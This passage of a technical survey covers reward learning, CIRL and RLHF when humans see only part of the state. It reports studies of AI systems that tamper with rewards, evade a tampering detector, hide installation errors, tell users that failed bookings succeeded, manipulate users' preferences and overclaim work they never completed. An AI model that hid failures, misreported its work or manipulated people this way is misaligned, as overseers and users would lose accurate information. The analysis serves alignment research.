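Everitt and colleagues also proved more general results about corrupted rewards. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. Some states may be known to be safe, meaning their observed reward is correct. The others are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. One agent maximises the observed reward. Another, which they treat as an idealisation of CIRL, uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward.

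The second agent can do as badly as the first. Suppose there are ten risky states whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent visits them all and settles in the one that looks best, which for most sensible priors is the one showing 1. But in one possible world, two states are corrupt: the state showing 1 is really worth 0.1, and the state showing 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent loses 0.9 on every step and sees nothing to make it reconsider. In general, the average loss per step, called regret, approaches

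1 − 1/|S_risky|

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. With a hundred of them it is 0.99. This holds even though the agent can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find plenty of states with high rewards. It is a worst case, though, and the agent's choice may still be the best bet given its prior.

One defence is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, so it is unlikely to pick a corrupt state if there are only a few. With the best threshold, its regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², where q is the number of corrupt states and |S| is the total number of states. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and 0.69 if two in ten are. In a small gridworld with one corrupt tile and four good ones, quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.01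 for a standard learner. With only one good tile, they averaged 0.05 to 0.38.

Agents do better with what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. One observation from a safe state is enough. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote, in which at least q + 1 correct reports outnumber at most q wrong ones. The average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence then falls to zero.

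CIRL often fails to meet this condition, because a person's actions mainly reveal the relative value of states they could soon reach. In the example, the study is uncorrupted but uninformative, so all the evidence comes from the cellar. The problem would be solved if the supervisor could say, while in the study, which room they preferred. Everitt and colleagues expect stories about human life, and careful human evaluations made back in the laboratory, to meet the condition more easily. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

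The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions can't change which states are corrupt. An agent that builds a delusion box violates the second assumption. The vote also fails if more than q states are wrong in the same way, and a person's systematic mistakes could easily produce that.

#### A test of decoupled feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent collected apples, and the simulator stored its feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push or throw. The agent sampled two actions independently from the same policy, carried out one and asked for approval of the other.

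Suppose kicking a block adds 100 to the next score. An ordinary agent credits the extra 100 to the kick, but the decoupled agent credits it to whichever action it asked about, so kicking gains no advantage on average. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the decoupled agent's expected update, as long as it adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
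| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately sampled action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agent maximised one step at a time, so it had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that couldn't gain from tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about human judges who are mistaken. The proof also assumes that no action raises the score only when the agent asks about that same action, and Uesato and colleagues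 think this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

They see CIRL as another way to discourage tampering, since an assistant that is unsure of the reward has a reason to keep its feedback reliable. But that approach needs accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. The assistant in the cellar had a further problem, because its uncertainty was reasonable but it had no way to reduce it.

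### The house with hidden flaws

In another early objection to CIRL, the assistant's senses work correctly. The assistant builds a house, and the client either approves it or has it torn down. If the assistant builds openly, the house is flawless 80 percent of the time and the client can see any flaws. The assistant can also build in a way that always hides them. A house built openly is worth 10 if approved, and any demolished house is worth 0. An approved house built the second way is worth −100 to a client who objects to concealment. The assistant assigns probability p to the client being someone who thinks concealment is wonderful, for whom that house is worth 11.

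Building openly has an expected reward of 0.8 · 10 = 8. The expected reward of concealment depends on how the client responds, and a CIRL assistant assumes that the client sees the full state and responds as well as possible. A client who objects to concealment would demolish the house, for a reward of 0, and a client who likes it would approve the house, for a reward of 11. If p is the probability that the client likes concealment, its expected reward is 11p, which exceeds 8 only if p is above 8/11, or about 0.73. For a single house, an assistant with p = 0.5 builds openly.

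If n more houses will follow, concealment can also pay as an experiment. The assistant expects the client's verdict to reveal their type, after which it can conceal flaws for 11 a house or build openly for 8. Trying it once beats always building openly when

11p + n(11p + 8(1 − p)) > 8(n + 1), or p > 8/(11 + 3n)

With ten more houses to build, the threshold is just under 0.2. With a hundred, it is below 0.03.

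Now suppose the real client objects to concealment but can't see the flaws, so approves the house. The assistant believed that only a client who liked concealment would approve it, so p rises to 1 and the assistant hides the flaws in every later house. Over eleven houses, the client ends up with −1,100 instead of the 88 expected from building openly.

Modeling the client as Boltzmann-rational, the usual way to allow for mistakes, doesn't help. A client who objected to concealment would approve the house with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰/(e⁻¹⁰⁰ + 1), so a single approval multiplies the odds that they like concealment by about 10⁴³. If the hidden flaws did more harm, an approval would make the assistant even more certain that the client wants them hidden.

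Here too the reward correctly assigns −100 to the outcome, but the model of the human wrongly assumes that the client sees flaws the assistant has hidden. Suppose the model instead has the client approve every such house because they can't see what is wrong. Approval then gives no information about θ, so experimenting is pointless, and concealment is worth 11p − 100(1 − p). That beats building openly only if p is above 108/111, or about 0.97. With an accurate model of what the client can see, the same reward over true states gives the assistant a strong reason not to hide anything. CIRL can't include that model because it assumes both players see the state.

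A companion example has the same cause but no deception. Someone gives up on a puzzle that they can't solve without a hint. An assistant that assumes they could have solved it concludes that they didn't want to, and if giving a hint has any downside, it never offers one.

Laidlaw and colleagues used their Minecraft game to measure how much a wrong human model can hurt an assistant's performance. They trained an assistant with each of their eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the poor results to the assumption that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational. The test didn't cover mistakes about what people can see, since every human model was given a full view of the building.

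Everitt and colleagues' 2021 analysis of reward tampering shows that an assistant which learns the intended reward directly, as in CIRL, has only one reason to influence the data a person gives it, which is to make the data more informative. This result doesn't cover the house example, because it assumes that the data don't affect the state of the world. The client's verdict is both the evidence about θ and the decision on whether the house stands, so the assistant may also want to influence the verdict to change what happens to the house. Even seeking better information can be harmful, since an assistant might interrogate someone by force to learn their preferences.

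### Actions that change what the human does

Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) argues that the assistant would manipulate people on purpose, making them confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

In the comments, the alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replied that θ is fixed before the assistant acts, as Shah later did. Taylor gave an example in which the assistant thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. People report their preference correctly 80 percent of the time with or without the drug, so giving it wouldn't make the person's answer more informative. Giving it has an expected value of 0.4 · 5 − 0.6 · 5 = −1, so the assistant doesn't.

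The result changes if the assistant uses one model to predict people and another to interpret them. Suppose it correctly predicts that anybody given heroin will say they like it, but still interprets the answer as 80 percent reliable. It then expects to end up 73 percent sure that the person likes heroin, which makes giving the drug worth about 2.3. In the house example, this assistant would foresee the client's approval, plan to interpret it as a liking for concealment, and value concealment at 11 however small p was. It would conceal flaws to get the approval, whereas the CIRL assistant conceals them by mistake or as an experiment.

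Taylor wrote out this two-model design as a guess at what Armstrong meant, and objected that nobody had proposed it. Christiano added that an ordinary Bayesian assistant has no reason to manipulate the person, even if it foresees how it will affect what the person says. But he conceded that we may never be able to specify an adequate model of how preferences produce behaviour. Another commenter reported that Hadfield-Menell knew CIRL could go wrong with irrational people and planned to have assistants consider a person's reward and psychology together.

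Armstrong answered that two conflicting models weren't necessary, because a single reward function could value heroin differently when the assistant forces it on someone. The same point comes up in the later exchange with Shah.

#### An open window and a video

Armstrong (2017), in *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window*, describes a milder case. A person values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The assistant can suggest either one, or it can first try to change the person's preferences. If it suggests a video about mountain climbing, the person will long for fresh air and value an open window at 4. If it suggests reading about local pollution, the person will become frightened and value a closed window at 3. The video gives the assistant the highest expected reward, and afterwards the person endorses the open window.

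In Armstrong's example the video changes the person's values, but the argument also works if θ stays fixed and only their behaviour changes. The open window is then still worth 1 to them, so the assistant has lowered their reward by 1 while crediting itself with 4.

Unlike in the cellar and house cases, the problem here arises partly because the reward is defined over states. The full state includes whether the person has watched the video, so a reward function can give "open after the video" its own value. If θ could depend only on whether the window was open, no single θ would explain what the person does both with and without the video, and the assistant would have to treat one choice as an error. The extra detail in the state let Ingrid's assistant represent her interest in a view, but it also lets an assistant treat a manipulated choice as a preference. Whether it does so depends on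 its model of the human, which has to specify when a choice counts as a mistake.

Armstrong discussed versions of this with Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, and with Hadfield-Menell, but neither considered it a major problem. As Armstrong understood their objections, the assistant should be looking for the person's true reward and should recognise the video as interference with its evidence. Armstrong replied that recognising interference requires a theory of human bias. If the theory assumes that people make no errors, nothing counts as manipulation. If it allows too much bias, the assistant could decide that the person has preferred the open window all along. Armstrong wanted an assistant to give weight to what people say about their own preferences, including that they don't want a video to settle the matter. He asked for examples or proofs that CIRL would learn this from ordinary choices.

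*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later paper by Mindermann and Armstrong, gives reason to doubt that more observation will be enough. It shows that if we don't know how rational someone is, we can't separate what they want from how they go wrong just by watching their behaviour. Taylor had given a simple example in the 2016 comments. People may like apples, or they may dislike apples and act as if they liked them, and their behaviour is the same either way. The assistant in the cellar similarly couldn't tell a preference from a misreading. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, so the designer has to add assumptions about what counts as an error.

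*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which Armstrong wrote with Leike and others, separates two ways learning can go wrong. An agent can rig a learning process if its actions change what it expects to learn on average. It can also influence the process without rigging it, by changing what it learns but not the average. For example, an assistant that must serve whichever of two goals a person names could make them answer at random. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, they still are, but the answer no longer depends on what the person wants.

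A fixed θ that the assistant learns by Bayes' rule avoids both problems within the model. But according to *Pitfalls*, the designer must then work out a great deal in advance. For instance, if the true reward is whatever a parent would say when asked, the designer has to define both "parent" and "asking".

Evidence from other people may help prevent some manipulation. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers several people whose assistants learn from their behaviour, and proposes that each assistant assume everyone's reward functions are similar. Other people's actions are then evidence of what the assistant's own user wants, so the assistant has a reason to observe those actions without influencing them. The proposal prevents manipulation in a worked example. But if an assistant can make someone behave in any way, it can learn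 nothing about their reward from watching them.

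## A failed installation with a hidden error: learning from people who see only part of the state

The client who approved the house couldn't see its hidden flaws, and the assistant concluded from the approval that the client liked concealment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can lead to the same mistake. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat RLHF as a special case of assistance in which the human's only action is to say which of two outcomes they prefer. The system fits a reward function to many of these comparisons, then trains the assistant to maximise it. In their model, the assistant sees the full state, but the human compares outcomes based only on what they observed.

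### What the person's comparisons measure

Let s⃗ be the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task. Its return G(s⃗) is the total reward of those states. Standard RLHF assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and compare attempts by G.

A person who sees only the observations o⃗ has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues write B(s⃗ | o⃗) for the probability the person gives to each sequence, and assume that they judge by the return they expect:

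(B·G)(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗ | o⃗) G(s⃗)

The belief matrix B has a row for each thing the person might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. The entries in each row add up to 1, so multiplying a row by the vector of returns gives a weighted average of the returns.

The training system ignores B and credits the person's verdict to what really happened. If each sequence s⃗ always produces the same observations O(s⃗), then with unlimited comparisons the system learns the following function, apart from an additive constant:

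G_obs(s⃗) = (B·G)(O(s⃗))

Two attempts that look alike get the same score, however different they were. J is a policy's average of G, and J_obs is its average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then favours the policies with the highest J_obs, which are those that look best to the person. The assistant therefore learns to make the state look good, even though the person's preference is world-based, meaning that they care only about the state itself.

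### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an assistant installs a driver for a graphics card. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (software that lets programs compute on the card) normally, or try to install it with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. The person reads only the log. Installing the driver adds 1 to the person's reward, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the person dislikes being uninformed.

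If the log shows only the driver, either the assistant stopped after installing the driver or CUDA failed silently. Let p_H be the probability the person assigns to a hidden failure. The table uses r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return G | Apparent return G_obs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed and the error was hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
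| CUDA failed and the error was shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA was installed | Driver installed, CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The short log has an expected return of (1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r), or 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever this is above −4, which means

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Installing it normally is worth 3.5 and appears to be worth 3.5. Suppressing errors is worth only 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to suppress them.

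The threshold falls as the person's dislike of concealment grows. At r = 15, a one-in-four suspicion is enough to make hiding look worse than failing openly, while at r = 0 the person must be certain.

The person's belief also stays the same while the assistant learns. If the person knew that this assistant always suppressed errors, they would set p_H to 1 and value the policy correctly. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for any person who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. Anton needed the same knowledge to interpret his assistant's silence. In an assistance game played well, the assistant may have reason to reveal an error so the person can act on it, but here the person only compares logs afterwards.

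More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But a person with p_H = 0.9 thinks the resulting short log probably hides a failed installation, and values it at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. Stopping can never look best while CUDA has any chance of working, because an assistant that suppresses errors leaves the same short log when it fails and a success message when it succeeds.

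### A log that nobody wants to read

In another example, which reverses the problem, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal installation prints nothing if it succeeds and a message if it fails. A "verbose" installation prints pages of detail, and reading them lowers the person's reward by r. Compared with stopping after Python, installing NumPy raises the reward by 5 and a failed attempt lowers it by 1.

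Let p_D be the probability the person assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python. The figures below again use r = 1 and a success rate of one half.

| Action after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if p_D = 0.9 | Apparent value if p_D = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install NumPy normally | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
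| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The assistant does nothing if the person is trusting, and gets credit for a package it never tried to install, but prints the long log as proof of work if the person is sceptical. The switch comes at p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 0.3 with these numbers, where p is the chance of success. RLHF never selects the normal installation, although it is the best option.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

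Lang and colleagues describe these failures with two kinds of error. The overestimation error of an attempt is G_obs − G when the attempt looks better than it was, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when the attempt looks worse than it was, and zero otherwise. E⁺ and E⁻ are, respectively, the averages of these errors over all the attempts a policy might produce.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that it makes the person overestimate more and looks better to them. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, meaning that it makes the person underestimate less but produces less real value. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work. The adviser learns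 more about what the student did, but they never discuss what to do next.

They then prove that these are the only ways for such a policy to go wrong when observations are deterministic. Compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject, a policy that RLHF selects but that isn't truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. For every policy,

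J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so the left side is larger, and on the right side either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. If E⁺ has risen, the higher J_obs makes this deceptive inflation. If E⁻ has fallen, the lower J makes it overjustification. For example, suppressing CUDA errors raised the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowered the true value from 3.5 to 3, and the resulting gap of 1.5 is all overestimation. The assistant that stopped after Python shows both failures, since it also avoids cases where the human would have undervalued a silent success.

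These definitions don't require an intention to deceive. An assistant can inflate its performance by hiding a bad outcome it didn't cause. The theorem also doesn't establish how often RLHF will pick a suboptimal policy, which depends on what people can see and how they interpret it.

### What a perfect model of the person can't recover

The obvious fix, telling the learner about B, lets it attribute each verdict to what the person thought had happened. But even with unlimited comparisons, the learner can recover only B·G, up to a constant. It cannot detect any change to G that leaves all of the person's expected returns the same.

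In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether the assistant left error messages on or switched them off. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both, but the assistant can learn from the person's comparisons only that the average is 10. The person would make the same choices if the reward for success were 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. An assistant that adopted this reward would suppress error messages every time, even with a perfect model of the person.

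The invisible changes form the kernel of B, written ker B, the set of changes that B turns into zero. Only some of them matter, because the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. If Γ is the matrix that adds up state rewards into returns, the possible returns form its image, im Γ. The overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, remains undetermined, and Lang and colleagues call it the *ambiguity*.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The person is unsure what happened only when the log mentions Python alone, and the learner can work out the value of stopping after Python from the person's reactions to other logs. If p_D is 0.1 and the Python-only log is worth 0.5 more than stopping, a silent success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

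Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies when nobody knows how rational a person is, but the ambiguity here remains even when the learner knows exactly how the person thinks.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair in four small simulations, with a penalty of 1 for hiding errors or printing the long log.

| Example and chance of success | Person's belief about a short log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct B | Best action |
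| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | p_H = 0.5 | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install normally |
| CUDA, 10% | p_H = 0.9 | Install normally | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | p_D = 0.9 | Stop | Install normally | Install normally |
| NumPy, 50% | p_D = 0.1 | Verbose log | Install normally | Install normally |

Modelling what the person could see produced the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never did. It failed in the top row because of the ambiguity. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The learner also had a simulated person's exact choice probabilities and a correct B, which nobody has for a real evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the proof applies only when there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, a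 return function that fits all the feedback can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the limits on what the person could see.

People don't assign probabilities to whole histories of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace those histories with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner with access to their beliefs could attribute the praise to grasping. With features, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

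Nobody has a list of a person's features, so Lang and Forré also prove that a less exact model is enough. It must be able to represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and have no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested the idea.

### Language models whose users can't check

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, set up a chatbot experiment very close to the CUDA example. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, over several rounds on thumbs up or down from simulated users, who tended to react badly to news of an error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone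 through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, discouragement replaced the lies. Talking a user out of a trip also changes what they ask for, so a check for false statements misses it.

In a therapy setting, the same researchers had only 2 percent of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest. The user can read everything the chatbot does here, so the problem is how they judge it, and a correct B would not fix that. All the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how common such feedback is.

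*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop where the customer sees only part of the state. The assistant has a table of each product's features, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on its price. A larger language model played the customer and rated each conversation when it ended. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero.

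*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines what the trained models say. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

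The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims. RLHF had weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its statements to the customer, without making it much more confused about the products.

#### A disputed experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge a model's answers. Some had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly, and others had ten minutes to check a computer program. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved more of its answers, but hardly any more were correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent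 with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious faults in this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the passage. In one of the reading set-ups, they switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, so the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

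Their test covered one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the work with human raters. When they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though it didn't start gaining reward at the expense of accuracy either. So the cut passages can't fully explain the original result. They don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead.

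The faults make the study poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the set-up still resembles Lang and colleagues' theory. Without the passage, a reward model can't observe whether an answer is true, so it can reward only how convincing the argument sounds. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

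#### Recent agents

The 2026 studies mostly examine finished AI agents, so they can measure how far the agents' reports differ from what happened but can't prove why. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what customer-service agents told customers with the company's database. In 9,876 simulated conversations, the agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those failures. They claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, compared with 3 percent on telecoms tasks.

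In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently. That fits the idea that false reports are more common when nobody can check them, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Advani says more settings of this kind are needed to isolate the cause.

*GAUGE* (2026) gives an example in which a customer asks an agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. One order never changes, but the agent reports that both changes are complete, and the customer leaves satisfied. An automated judge of satisfaction gives the conversation 7 out of 7, and a human panel gives it 5.5.

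Having another AI model do the rating may not solve this problem. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, using several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

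*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing collections of files. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line of it had reached the agent. Even by that lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

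Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. All the files fit within the models' memory limits, and the agents had instructions to report what they had covered. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training can reward apparent completion over honesty, but their own test involved no training.

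*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests the effect of training a model with a reward that depends directly on how far it shifts someone's beliefs. Training on that outcome alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrications, some deceptive and others hallucinated, because the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways to persuade. Giving the model explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took its methods into account made it better behaved and more persuasive. Honesty and a good appearance don't always conflict, but a reward for appearance alone doesn't reward honesty itself.

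### Rating after the outcome, or asking the assistant

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues propose collecting the rating later, after the simulated customer has decided what to buy and learned from a simulation how the purchase turned out. The assistant can influence an immediate rating by exaggerating, because that rating depends on the outcome the customer expects. The later rating depends instead on the simulated outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it takes no account of the assistant's sales talk, so exaggerating doesn't change the outcome.

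When the assistant was trained on ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the score ended above zero. This assistant also did better on both measures in an online study with real people. The method works well in a shop because the customer eventually finds out whether the television has the right resolution. In the CUDA case, the evaluator would have to see a later program fail because CUDA was missing. If a fault never came to light within the simulated period, the assistant would still get a good rating.

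Another option is to inspect a few attempts in full and rate the rest from partial observations. Lang and colleagues mention this as a way to balance the effort of inspection against accuracy.

They also point to *eliciting latent knowledge*, a research problem Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. In the CUDA example, the assistant sees the full state, so it knows the installation failed even when the log doesn't show it. If the evaluator could ask whether the installation failed and get a truthful answer, they could rate the attempt almost as if they had seen the full state, and nobody would need to specify B.

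It is difficult to get the assistant to answer truthfully. If people reward the answers that seem right to them, the assistant again learns to say what they already believe, and its answers can mislead them just as the log can. The evaluator needs a way to read the assistant's internal representation of the state and translate it into terms a person understands. Lang and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

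## A filtered list of software versions: when an aligned assistant limits what the human sees

An assistant trained on human feedback can learn to hide a failed installation, because its evaluator sees only the log. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell build an assistance game around a similar installation, and in that game the best assistant reveals its failures.

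The assistant is working on a remote machine with logging switched off. It can try to install CUDA straight away or switch logging on first. The installation succeeds half the time either way. The programmer then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Skipping the experiment earns 0.

With logging off, running the experiment has an expected reward of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = −0.5, so she skips it and both players get 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success, so the average reward is 0.5. The assistant therefore switches logging on, although the log will show the assistant's own failure half the time. The log is valuable because she acts on it, and no part of the reward is for honesty.

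### Two observation channels and one reward

This example is a partially observable assistance game (POAG). The definition keeps the eight items of CIRL and adds a set of possible observations for each player, along with a rule for what they receive:

O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A)

After each step, this distribution gives the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A, given the new state and both actions. Since the assistant's action a_A is an input, the assistant can affect what the human sees. Each player chooses actions using only their own past observations and actions, except that the human also knows θ. The reward is still R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which takes neither observation as an input.

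This small change makes the game much harder to solve. CIRL could be reduced to a single-agent problem because θ was the only private information, but in a POAG each player may also have private observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems in general, even with only a few agents. If the players could share everything they saw, the game would become an ordinary POMDP, which is still hard to solve but probably much easier. The efficient algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* cover only a narrower case.

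### What she can still believe

A programmer who knows the assistant's policy can treat the assistant as part of the world. She adds its past observations and its last action to the hidden state and applies Bayes' rule as usual. Emmons and colleagues use this construction to prove that her beliefs stay calibrated even if the assistant limits what she sees, meaning that things she considers 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time.

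For example, if the assistant always leaves logging off, she learns nothing from a blank screen and correctly gives the installation a 50 percent chance of success. If it deletes the log only after failures, she can infer from a blank screen that the installation failed. Limiting her observations can leave her more uncertain, but it can't make her confidently wrong, so Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy between rounds by a rule she knows, or if she starts with calibrated probabilities for the policies it might have.

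These are demanding conditions. Someone using a language model usually has only a rough idea of when it leaves things out.

### An assistant with nothing private to convey

An action is *observation interference* if the assistant has another action with the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward that would give the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if the human could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, without looking at the state, but couldn't do the reverse. She could delete everything in a full log to get a blank screen, but couldn't recover the log from the blank screen, so installing CUDA with logging off is interference.

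Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything the assistant observes from her own observations. In any optimal policy pair where the assistant interferes, it can replace each interfering action with the more informative one. The human can then discard the extra information and act exactly as before, so the total reward is unchanged. She knows when to do this because she knows everything the assistant has seen.

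### Hiding the versions that won't work

In the next example, the programmer asks for a list of CUDA versions. There are ten, some of which are available, and only some of those work with her other software. This time the assistant knows something she doesn't, which is which versions are compatible, but it can't send her a message. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. It therefore has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible actions, and all of them are interference except leaving the list alone. She then tries to install one version and gets a reward of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

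The assistant does best by removing every incompatible version, because any version the human picks from the rest will work. In the formal version of the game, all combinations of available and compatible versions are equally likely, provided at least one version is both. If she saw the full list, her choice would work only about 53 percent of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference. She doesn't have to know about the filter, since she can take the list at face value and still choose correctly.

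The full list looks more informative than the filtered one, yet it leads to worse choices. This seems to contradict the rule that information never has negative value to someone deciding alone.

A filtered list can give the human information that the full list doesn't. Suppose version 4 is missing. If she knows only that the assistant removed it, she knows less than she would from the full list. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she also knows that every version left on the list will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. She still can't tell whether version 4 is incompatible or was never available, so neither list can be worked out from the other.

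Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which applies to policies. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the state and immediate reward but give the human more information, assuming she knows which policy the assistant is following. The filter interferes as an action but not as a policy.

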